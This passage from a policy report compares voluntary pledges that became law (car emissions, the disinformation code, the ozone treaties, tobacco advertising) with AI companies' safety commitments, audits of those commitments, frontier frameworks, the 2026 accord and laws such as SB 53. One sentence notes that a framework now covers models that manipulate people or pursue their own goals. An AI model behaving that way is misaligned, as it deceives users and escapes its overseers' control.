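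The treaty evidence is harder to apply to AI companies. An AI company that delays a model can lose customers within weeks, whereas a government that stops torturing prisoners doesn't usually get conquered by a neighbour as a result. Campaigners against torture can also interview victims and their families. When an AI company skips a test, much of the evidence stays inside the company, so outside groups would depend heavily on employees who are willing to talk.

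King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care's weak results without informants because the government already required companies to report their emissions. They thought such a study would be almost impossible in many industries without such rules. This is a reason for AI campaigners who can win only a modest law to ask for compulsory, comparable reporting on tests and incidents, which would also let outsiders check companies' voluntary promises.

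## Case histories of pledges outside AI that did or did not become binding

Weak commitments by European carmakers, social media platforms, British cigarette companies and the governments that signed the ozone treaties all later became at least partly binding. This took less than four years for the ozone treaties and about thirty-two for British tobacco advertising.

### Carmakers and the 140-gram promise

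In June 1996 the European Union's environment ministers said the average new car should emit 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. The average was then about 186 grams. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, asked the carmakers' association, ACEA, for an offer.

Milor (2025), in *Beyond Voluntary*, reconstructed the negotiations from the archives of the French carmaker PSA. ACEA first offered 155 grams by 2005, using an outdated test that made the figure look about 9 percent lower. The Commission rejected this as business as usual. In February 1998 officials showed the companies early plans for a law that included tax penalties and trade bans, and told them they would accept no target above 140 grams. The companies also feared the European Parliament, which was discussing a figure of 90 grams. Three weeks later ACEA offered 140 grams by 2008.

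That is close to how economists' bargaining models predict a voluntary agreement will come about, and the companies wrote down what they expected in return. In its commitment of July 1998, which the Commission annexed to *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998), ACEA assumed that its promise was a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new rules on car emissions for as long as ACEA kept it. The companies also secured a clause keeping individual companies' results out of official reports.

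In the *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the Commission announced that it would propose legislation if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it. It would judge progress in particular against an interim range of 165 to 170 grams in 2003.

This tripwire failed because the companies cleared it easily. The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010) gives ACEA's average for each year:

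| Year | 2000 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grams per kilometre | 169.2 | 162.5 | 160.7 | 160.0 | 159.7 | 157.0 | 152.3 |

In 2003 ACEA was ahead of its interim range, but it had been cutting about 2.2 grams a year since 2000 and now needed to cut 4.5 grams a year to reach 140 on time. Instead it slowed down, and the average fell by only one gram between 2004 and 2006. ACEA had warned in 1998 that reductions would start slowly and speed up later, a schedule that suits companies if the penalty for failure also comes later.

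The yearly figures let the Commission act before the deadline. In *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (7 February 2007), it wrote that "the voluntary agreement did not succeed" and that it would turn to legislation. It proposed a regulation that December, and the Parliament and the member governments adopted it on 23 April 2009. By then ACEA had delivered nearly three-quarters of the cut it had promised, missing its target by 12 grams.

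The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average target of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars. The target applied to 65 percent of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015. A manufacturer that exceeded its own target had to pay €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company that sold 100,000 cars at five grams over its target would owe €235 per car, or €23.5 million. From 2019 every gram cost €95, so the same company would owe €47.5 million.

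The pledge helped shape this law. In 2000 the EU had set up a system to monitor average emissions from new cars, partly so that it could check the carmakers' promise without relying on their data. The legislators wrote in the regulation's preamble that they were building on this system. They also reversed the concession most useful to the companies by requiring the Commission to publish each manufacturer's average beside its target. Supporters of the ratchet expect lawmakers to inherit tested methods in this way.

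The pledge probably also delayed the law. In the same years, EU institutions were writing ordinary legislation on other exhaust pollutants, and members of the Parliament made it stricter. That suggests they could have passed a law on carbon dioxide too. But member governments had refused to tax carbon dioxide in both 1992 and 1995, and the Commission's environment officials admitted that they were struggling to draft a directive. Without the pledge, a law might have passed several years earlier, but it's hard to believe it would have passed in 1998.

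ACEA also made a pledge on pedestrian safety in 2001, and the EU replaced it with a directive in 2003. This took two years, while the carbon dioxide pledge took eleven to become law, even though both involved the same industry and the Commission. Milor attributes the difference to the Commission's industry department, which cared more about safety and pollutants than about carbon dioxide. If so, the later law depended less on the wording of the pledge than on how much the officials who received it wanted a law.

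### The disinformation code

Google, Facebook and other companies agreed on a code of practice against online disinformation in 2018. The European Commission assessed the code and published guidance on its shortcomings in May 2021. On 16 June 2022, 34 signatories presented a much more detailed version. According to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Disinformation*, it had 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, and signatories had to report on them regularly. Each signatory could still choose which commitments to accept.

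Up to this point, the case had gone as supporters of the ratchet hope. A vague promise had become specific within four years, and the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to reduce the risks their services create, offered a way to back it with penalties. The Commission planned to recognise the code under that law.

Companies then promised less. X had already left the code in 2023. In January 2025 the remaining platforms submitted new lists of what they would accept. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) counted the measures that each of eleven services had signed up to and added them together:

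| Subject | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for fact-checkers | 73 | 26 |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 |
| Protection against fake accounts and similar manipulation | 47 | 42 |
| All measures, including others | 855 | 586 |

Some of these withdrawals mattered little. TikTok and Google's advertising service dropped a combined 48 measures on political advertising because they no longer accepted political adverts. That leaves 221 other withdrawals. Google Search, YouTube and LinkedIn abandoned every measure on fact-checking. TikTok kept most of its fact-checking measures only on condition that similar services did the same, so other companies' withdrawals gave it an excuse to follow.

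The timing fits the economists' ratchet effect. The platforms had accepted 855 measures when the code was voluntary and cut them by almost a third just before it gained legal weight. However, politics could also explain the cut, because American politics had changed that month and Meta's chief executive had just attacked EU rules as censorship. Meta's own choices fit the political explanation less well. It kept nearly all its fact-checking measures in Europe, though with a note that it might reconsider, while announcing an end to fact-checking in the United States.

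The Commission endorsed the code on 13 February 2025, and recognition took effect on 1 July. Signatories now face annual audits of their compliance. Joining is still voluntary, but a platform that stays out must show that its own measures work at least as well, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. The code has become only partly binding, because a regulator can punish a breach of the Digital Services Act but not a breach of the code itself.

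The trigger was the new law, which covers far more than disinformation. The pledge helped by giving regulators a detailed benchmark that they would otherwise have had to write, though the companies were able to edit it first.

Outsiders have seen little improvement in practice. Botan (2026), in *Accountability in name only*, compared the platforms' reports with a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries and called the platforms' cooperation "more performative than substantive". Fact-checkers rarely learned whether their work had led a platform to label a post or show it to fewer people. This is decoupling several years into a pledge that had already been tightened once. Botan suggested moving from voluntary cooperation towards mandatory rules.

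The number of signatories, by contrast, had grown from 34 to 42 by the time of the endorsement, according to Euronews (2025). A French climate group joined in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation, as Torrente (2026) announced in *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*. Anyone judging the code by its membership would think it had grown stronger throughout.

### The ozone treaties

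Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, opened for signature on 22 March 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research, monitor the ozone layer and share information about CFC production. Although the convention was a treaty, it contained no binding controls or targets, so governments committed to little more than a company does when it makes a voluntary pledge.

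Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Negotiators were soon working on a protocol, which governments signed in Montreal on 16 September 1987. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It came into force on 1 January 1989, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. On 29 June 1990, in London, governments agreed to end the use of those CFCs by 2000 and to create a fund to help developing countries switch.

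Governments signed the strict Montreal Protocol a year before the weak Vienna Convention came into force on 22 September 1988. Belgium signed the convention on the day it opened for signature but did not ratify it until October 1988, according to UNEP's *Status of the 1985 Vienna Convention* (1990).

Of the four cases, this one best supports the ratchet. The convention gave governments a forum for negotiating and a legal structure to which they could add protocols, and they used both almost immediately. But the Antarctic discovery would have caused alarm even without a convention, and governments might have met to negotiate anyway. The convention probably saved them time, but it was not solely responsible for the result.

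The convention was also unusual because the governments that made the weak promise could make the strict rule themselves, without any company's consent. A small number of chemical firms made most of the world's CFCs, and they had less to lose than carmakers or platforms because several could expect to sell the replacements. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join and protected members from being undercut.

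### Tobacco advertising in Britain

Britain banned cigarette adverts on television by law in 1965. In 1970 a report to the World Health Organization's annual assembly called for an end to all cigarette advertising and promotion. Sir Keith Joseph, the minister responsible for health, said the British government would instead control tobacco use through voluntary agreement with the industry, according to *Key dates in tobacco regulation*, a chronology by the anti-smoking charity ASH.

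Under the first agreement, in 1971, cigarette packs carried the warning "Smoking can damage your health", and adverts told readers that every pack had a government warning. Ministers and companies revised the terms in 1972 and 1977, and voluntary agreements governed most tobacco advertising for another 25 years or so.

A company could keep all of these promises and go on advertising. The early agreements dealt mainly with the wording required on packs and adverts. Later ones, in the 1980s and 1990s, also limited spending on posters and restricted where adverts could appear, for example near schools. But the agreements had no overall target like the carmakers' 140 grams, so nobody could publish a similar chart showing that the industry had failed.

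The ban on tobacco advertising began as a promise in Labour's 1997 manifesto. Labour won the election, but Parliament did not pass the *Tobacco Advertising and Promotion Act 2002* (2002) until 7 November 2002. From 14 February 2003 the Act prohibited tobacco adverts on billboards and in the press, as the law firm Farrer & Co explained in *Good for the Heart?* (2003). A ban on direct marketing followed that May. Tobacco sponsorship of global events, mainly Formula One motor racing, remained legal until 2005, according to ASH's *Tobacco Advertising and Promotion*.

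In the early 1970s the agreement probably displaced a stronger rule, or at least gave ministers something to offer instead. Campaigners were already asking for a ban, and the television ban had shown that the state could impose one. By the 1990s the agreements seem to have mattered little. A party that wanted a ban replaced one in government that had preferred voluntary agreements, and nothing in the agreements caused that change.

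### What the faster cases had

The intervals below run from the first commitment in each history to the day the first binding rule came into force.

| Pledge | Start | First binding rule in force | Interval in years | Trigger | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaties | 22 March 1985 | 1 January 1989 | 3.8 | Alarm over Antarctic ozone loss | Member governments, through national law and trade limits |
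| Disinformation code | 2018 | 1 July 2025, in part | About 7 | The Digital Services Act | European Commission, for breaches of the Act |
| Car emissions | July 1998 | 8 June 2009 | 10.9 | Published figures showing slow progress | European Commission, through payments per gram |
| UK tobacco advertising | 1971 | 14 February 2003 | About 32 | 1997 election promise | Local trading standards officers and the courts |

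These figures depend on when one starts and stops counting. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol only two and a half years after the Vienna Convention opened. The first binding limits on car emissions began to apply in January 2012, more than thirteen years after the pledge. ACEA had also promised in October 1991 to cut emissions by 10 percent, and counting from then adds almost seven years.

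In all four cases somebody already had the power to legislate. That power may be necessary, but it can't explain why one case took four years and another thirty-two. British ministers could have proposed a full advertising ban at any time after 1971.

Having a measurable target distinguished the cases more clearly. Carmakers had promised a number, officials published the results every year, and the Commission could point to the shortfall when it asked for a law. The tobacco agreements had no such overall target. The disinformation code falls in between because it has indicators but relies heavily on the platforms' own reports. A number isn't enough if the early milestones are easy, as the carmakers' 2003 range showed.

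The ozone treaties moved fastest, even though the original promise contained no target. Scientists were measuring the atmosphere independently, so the discovery of ozone loss did not depend on anyone reporting a broken pledge. The discovery also came as a shock, unlike the slow drift in car emissions. Governments acted on it before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic losses.

Cheap substitutes probably helped as well. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, so a ban on CFCs required little change from consumers. Carmakers had better engines available, but buyers were choosing bigger and more powerful cars, which offset part of the gain. Cigarette companies barred from television could advertise through posters and sponsorship, so they could easily accept a partial ban, but a complete ban left them no comparable alternative and gave them strong reason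 to resist.

Four cases are too few to determine how much each of the five conditions contributed. The ozone treaties had the shock, the substitutes and signatories who could legislate, so it is unclear whether any one of these would have been enough alone.

Judged by these conditions, the White House accord of 2026 resembles the tobacco agreements more than the carmakers' promise. It sets no overall target, although outsiders can at least see whether a company meets its deadline for hiring auditors. A developer also has no cheap substitute for its most capable model, so if it holds that model back, it has only its older models to sell.

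### The pledges nobody wrote about

All four pledges in the table led to at least some binding rule, but the table can't show how often pledges become binding. Their histories are well documented partly because a law followed. A pledge that companies forget after three years leaves few official documents and gives historians little reason to look for them.

Many cases could be missing from the published histories. According to Milor, EU member states had more than 300 voluntary environmental agreements by 1997. Suppose 30 of 300 agreements became law, and researchers wrote about 20 of those 30 but only 5 of the other 270. A reader of the published histories would find that 20 of 25 agreements, or 80 percent, had become law, when the true rate was 10 percent.

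A pledge can disappear with little public record, as one of ACEA's did. In 1995 ACEA decided to promise a 15 percent cut by 2005, but it planned to use the promise only in private lobbying and not to announce it prominently. Historians know about this plan because PSA's archives contain the discussion. Three years later, the 140-gram commitment replaced the promise.

The bias can also make voluntary action look less useful than it is. If a voluntary programme works so well that nobody asks for a law, it won't appear in a list of pledges that became binding, and it may not be studied as a failure either. Such a programme would still not be a success for the ratchet strategy, which aims at law.

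Part of the disinformation code lapsed without a law to replace it. In 2022 Google accepted eleven measures on fact-checking for YouTube and nine for its search engine. By January 2025 it had dropped all twenty, and EU law does not require platforms to use fact-checkers. Asked about Meta possibly withdrawing from its commitments too, an EU official told the news agency AFP that "we cannot force them to stay", in a story carried by Courthouse News. The table still lists the code as one that became binding.

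To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to trace every pledge made in a given period, regardless of outcome. The 300 or so agreements from 1997 would be a reasonable starting point, if the records survive.

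## Audits of how AI companies kept their pledges

Researchers have checked whether each company kept the 2023 White House commitments, so these pledges are unlikely to vanish from the record as many of Europe's environmental agreements may have done. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories, 15 of which signed in 2023 and one, Apple, in July 2024.

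The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the text. A company earned a point if its own published documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator required. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses didn't count. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording, which often left even people who had studied the pledge closely unable to tell whether a company had kept it.

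Companies satisfied 52 percent of the indicators on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 (83 percent), and Apple came last with four.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Public reports on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 50% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
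| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 11 |

The watermarking score overstates how well the companies kept this pledge. Anthropic, for example, received all four watermarking points by default because it made no audio or image models. Without the watermarking commitment, the overall average falls to 46 percent.

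The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 42.5 percent. None of the September group scored any points on the security of model weights. The September companies had at least 15 months to act before the scoring, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the gap.

Six of the July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and they had the six highest scores. Inflection, which also signed in July but wasn't a member, scored 37 percent, the same as four of the September companies. This suggests that the kind of company mattered more than the date of signing, though Inflection is only one case. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely don't develop models, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them.

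The second round of signatures made the White House pledge look more complete, but those companies could show much less evidence of keeping it than the first signatories. This complicates the case for seeking as many signatures as possible, because Malhotra and colleagues found that a voluntary programme weakens demand for regulation most when the whole industry has joined.

### How one promise became a score

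In the commitment on model weights, companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal a model. Only Anthropic earned the point, because its responsible scaling policy mentions an insider risk programme in one of its security standards. Amazon scored zero because the researchers found no evidence specific to Nova, its own family of models. They found no relevant evidence at all for Apple or Adobe.

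Either result could be misleading. Amazon runs a large cloud business and presumably watches for dishonest employees, so it may protect Nova in the same way without publishing the details. Anthropic got its point because a document mentions a programme, but nobody tested whether the programme would catch a thief.

A score based on public documents can easily be too low, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports, required companies to publish anything. A company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping attackers, or may lack permission to disclose what it has told a government. The 17 percent score for model weights is therefore weak evidence that companies left their weights unprotected.

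Scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platform makes some child abuse impossible to detect. All 16 companies earned a point for having a forum for sharing information because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 also earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which helps them advertise. A high score on a promise that is easy to keep, like a government's compliance with a shallow treaty, is weak evidence that the promise changed anything.

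The scores also lack a baseline. Nobody applied the same 30 indicators to these companies in 2022, before they signed, or to similar companies that never signed, so OpenAI might have satisfied 25 of them without a pledge. Researchers studying Responsible Care were able to make both comparisons.

The companies judged themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta said that publishing material about its models fulfilled its promise to share information, but the researchers gave no credit for this because the promise required more than public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws but didn't say that these covered its AI systems. Anthropic published a more useful account, a page that lists each of its commitments beside the steps it had taken. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its commitments, but critics can use it to see which claims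 to dispute.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges state what counts as completion, fit each company's role and require regular public reports. Auditors under the 2026 accord report to company boards, so a repeat of this study in 2028 could have the same shortage of public evidence.

The 2023 commitments have at least lasted on paper. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the companies' pledges, as Wang and colleagues note in the shorter conference version of their paper, which gives the average score as 54 percent. A new administration has little reason to repeal pledges that have no legal force.

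### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company had to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025. METR keeps a public list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework.

Ten of those 12 were among the original 16 signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by September 2024, well before the deadline. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI had also published one by METR's December count. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had not, so they had missed the deadline by at least ten months. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on a user's own device. Of the four companies that signed later, Magic and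 Nvidia had published frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax had not.

At least a quarter of the original signatories broke the promise in the text that was easiest to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework almost 16 months after the deadline.

The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected public documents and sent each company a survey. Five companies replied. Seven outside experts then used 37 indicators to grade the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The experts could weigh the indicators within each area as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

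| Company | Signed at Seoul or later | Has a framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | D | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- | D- |
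| DeepSeek | No | No | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | Not graded | F |

Five of the seven signatories in this group had a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories did. Signing may have led companies to adopt frameworks, or companies that already took severe risks seriously may have been more willing to sign. Anthropic, for example, published its first policy eight months before the Seoul summit.

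The index also contains a small example of pledges lending companies legitimacy. According to the Future of Life Institute, the four companies without a framework gained some credit for signing relevant safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic". Busy legislators may well give more credit for such signatures than these expert reviewers did.

These grades are judgments by people worried about AI risk, and some of the indicators reflect the institute's own priorities. Companies can gain credit for answering its survey or for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The overall grades also cover matters such as military work and harm to chatbot users, which the Seoul commitments barely touch. Like Wang and colleagues, the institute had to assume that companies' reports were truthful.

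Employees could supply some of the missing evidence, but only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies. The institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### What the frameworks contain

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the 12 published frameworks. The first edition, in August 2024, covered three, so the practice of publishing frameworks spread quickly. The table shows how many of the 12 contained each element.

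| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on releasing a model | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

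Every company said how it would update its framework, but three did not set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Cohere, one of the three, also set no conditions for halting release or development, and its framework concentrated on risks such as malware and illegal discrimination. A company can therefore appear on METR's list of companies with published frameworks without accepting the strictest part of the Seoul commitments.

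METR counted whether an element was present, which is a poor measure of how strict it was. Meta wrote that it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", wording that does not commit it to using them.

The companies' thresholds had not improved much by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute found that they were still rarely quantitative, so outsiders could not tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Campos had made almost the same complaint in October 2023 about Anthropic's use of the word "unlikely".

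The frameworks were also weak in how they assigned authority. OpenAI's leadership could override its Safety Advisory Group, Meta's framework gave the board no power over releases, and xAI's named nobody with clear authority to decide. Executives at these companies could therefore proceed with a launch without breaking the written procedure, even if an employee cited the framework to object.

### What changed between versions

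Anthropic has revised its policy often. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 1.0 in September 2023, version 2.0 in October 2024 and two smaller revisions in the spring of 2025. Version 3.0 followed in February 2026, and Anthropic revised it three times by the end of May. Frequent revision may show that a company is learning, but it also makes it harder for critics to use the company's past promises against it, since the company may have already replaced them.

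The early version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In December 2025, METR still counted version 2.2 among the policies with conditions for halting both release and development. Version 3.0 weakened the promise to what one of the institute's reviewers described as a "consideration" of a pause that depends on what competitors do.

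Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework changed in a similar way. In its December 2025 comparison, METR listed version 3.0 as having conditions for halting release and development. By June 2026, a reviewer for the index judged that the company had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. Both assessments can be right, because METR recorded only whether such conditions existed.

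Other clauses in both companies' policies had become more demanding or remained fairly strong. Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover models that manipulate people, pursue their own goals or are used only inside the company. Anthropic had committed to third-party audits, and the reviewers rated its policy the most detailed of the five. But one reviewer found that Anthropic had "no independent audit" of its safety evaluations. That could be decoupling, or Anthropic may not have had time to carry out the promise.

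The companies mostly added work they could do while continuing to build and release AI models, and they loosened the clause that could have made them stop. The bargaining models would predict this for a pledge that a company is free to rewrite, because a company gives up far less by running more kinds of tests than by holding back a leading model.

OpenAI and Meta also weakened their pause pledges, according to the index. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took the findings to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

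The Future of Life Institute noted that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The companies may have been preparing to comply, not responding to critics or to their own earlier promises, so the improvements don't clearly show that companies strengthen their frameworks without legal pressure.

What companies said after weakening their promises offers supporters of the ratchet some encouragement. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. These statements partly follow METR's recommendation that companies lobby for industry-wide rules. But the pause they described depended on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that each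 could verify. The companies did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so legislators would have to settle these points before turning the statements into law.

### The 2026 accord after ten weeks

On the day the companies signed the White House accord, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Officials from his AI task force met the six companies on 3 December to agree on the first deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House's account of what they agreed.

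By 31 December, the deadline for hiring auditors, each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce how it will put its controls in place. Its minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, wording that would let a company whose committee meets in March say it had kept its pledge.

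A brief search found no company that had publicly named its auditor or the members of its board committee by 6 December. The first deadline was still more than three weeks away, so this was not yet a failure. The accord doesn't require companies to publish the names, so an outsider may not be able to tell on 1 January whether all six have complied.

The order of the deadlines could also cause trouble, because an auditor hired on 31 December may have no agreed standards to check against for another month. Each company will also write its own standards. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The chemical industry's outside audits, which enforced no set level of pollution, are a discouraging precedent.

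Payment is another problem. The index found that almost no company had obtained an independent review of its safety evaluations by June 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay some of their outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers could publish freely. An auditor under the accord will presumably also be paid by the company it audits. Outsiders would learn more from the auditor's contract than from its name, especially from any clause on what the auditor may publish and who can dismiss it.

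Officials at least have a record to help them judge which companies need the closest inspection. Among the accord's signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia scored between 50 and 83 percent on the 2023 commitments. xAI didn't sign those commitments, but the reviewers for the 2026 index found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and its framework didn't provide for any audit or oversight body.

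The accord could therefore change xAI the most, since a working safety team, an auditor and a board committee would all be substantial additions there. At Anthropic or OpenAI, some of the same steps may only rename existing work. The institute publishes its index twice a year, so its reviewers should be able to check during 2027 whether xAI has added any of these.

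## AI pledges that became law in California, New York and the European Union

Since 1 January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer that breaks its own safety framework. Such frameworks began as voluntary pledges. New York has passed a similar law, and the European Union has linked a code for AI developers to a statute with large fines. Supporters of seeking weak commitments first can cite all three as examples of such commitments becoming enforceable. How well the examples support that strategy depends on how much of the original pledges the laws kept, and on whether the laws would have passed without the pledges.

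### What each law requires

California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), covers anyone who has trained an AI model, or started to, with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

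When such a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk tests and state how much outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report any critical safety incident within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act is now nearly a copy of California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that they replaced much of the text with California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* states that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York kept some stricter provisions. Developers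 must report an incident within 72 hours, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office within the state's financial regulator can write detailed rules.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk, a threshold one-tenth of California's (DLA Piper, 2025). Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that explains how to do this. As with the EU's disinformation code, signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

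| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Broadly the same developers | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
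| Enforcer | Attorney General | New office in the financial regulator, and the Attorney General | European Commission |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* is the source for the New York penalties. California's maximum penalty equals 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

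### How a company's framework binds it

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The words "comply with" turn the developer's promises into legal duties. If a framework says that outsiders will test every model for six weeks before release, and the company allows them only two, the attorney general can now sue the company for that failure alone. Before 2026, critics could complain, and the Federal Trade Commission might have brought a case for deception. Another clause penalises materially false statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

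SB 53 also prevents a large developer from withdrawing its framework altogether, which the voluntary pledges allowed. The developer can still lower the standards in its framework without official approval, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. In the bargaining models, a first step helps the regulator most if the company can't go back on it, and SB 53 only partly prevents that.

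Under California's SB 53, each company sets the standard it must meet. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in their September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A developer that promises six weeks of testing and does only five has therefore broken the law, while a rival that promises no minimum and tests for one week has not. A cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise little and keep the wording loose.

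The penalty is also small next to the cost of compliance. In the earlier bargaining example, a company that cut its testing from six weeks to two would save $32 million, spending $4 million instead of $36 million. It would risk a penalty of $1 million, or a few million if a court counted several violations. The embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably deter it more than the penalty.

A company can also limit what the law covers by keeping its most ambitious promises in a separate, voluntary document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and said that its responsible scaling policy would remain voluntary. Two months later it weakened that policy's promise to pause. The attorney general probably couldn't have used SB 53 to hold Anthropic to the earlier wording, because the promise wasn't in the compliance framework.

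In February 2026, Fortune reported the first public allegation of a breach, in which a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, saying that the wording of its safety framework was ambiguous and that its safety report for the model had clarified what the framework meant. If a court accepted that defence, companies could gain by writing unclear rules and interpreting them after a release, whereas a ruling against OpenAI would give companies a reason to write more precisely, though perhaps also to promise less.

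### What survived from Seoul

The Seoul commitments, the SB 53 text and the EU code all deal with the same three matters, but they ask for different things.

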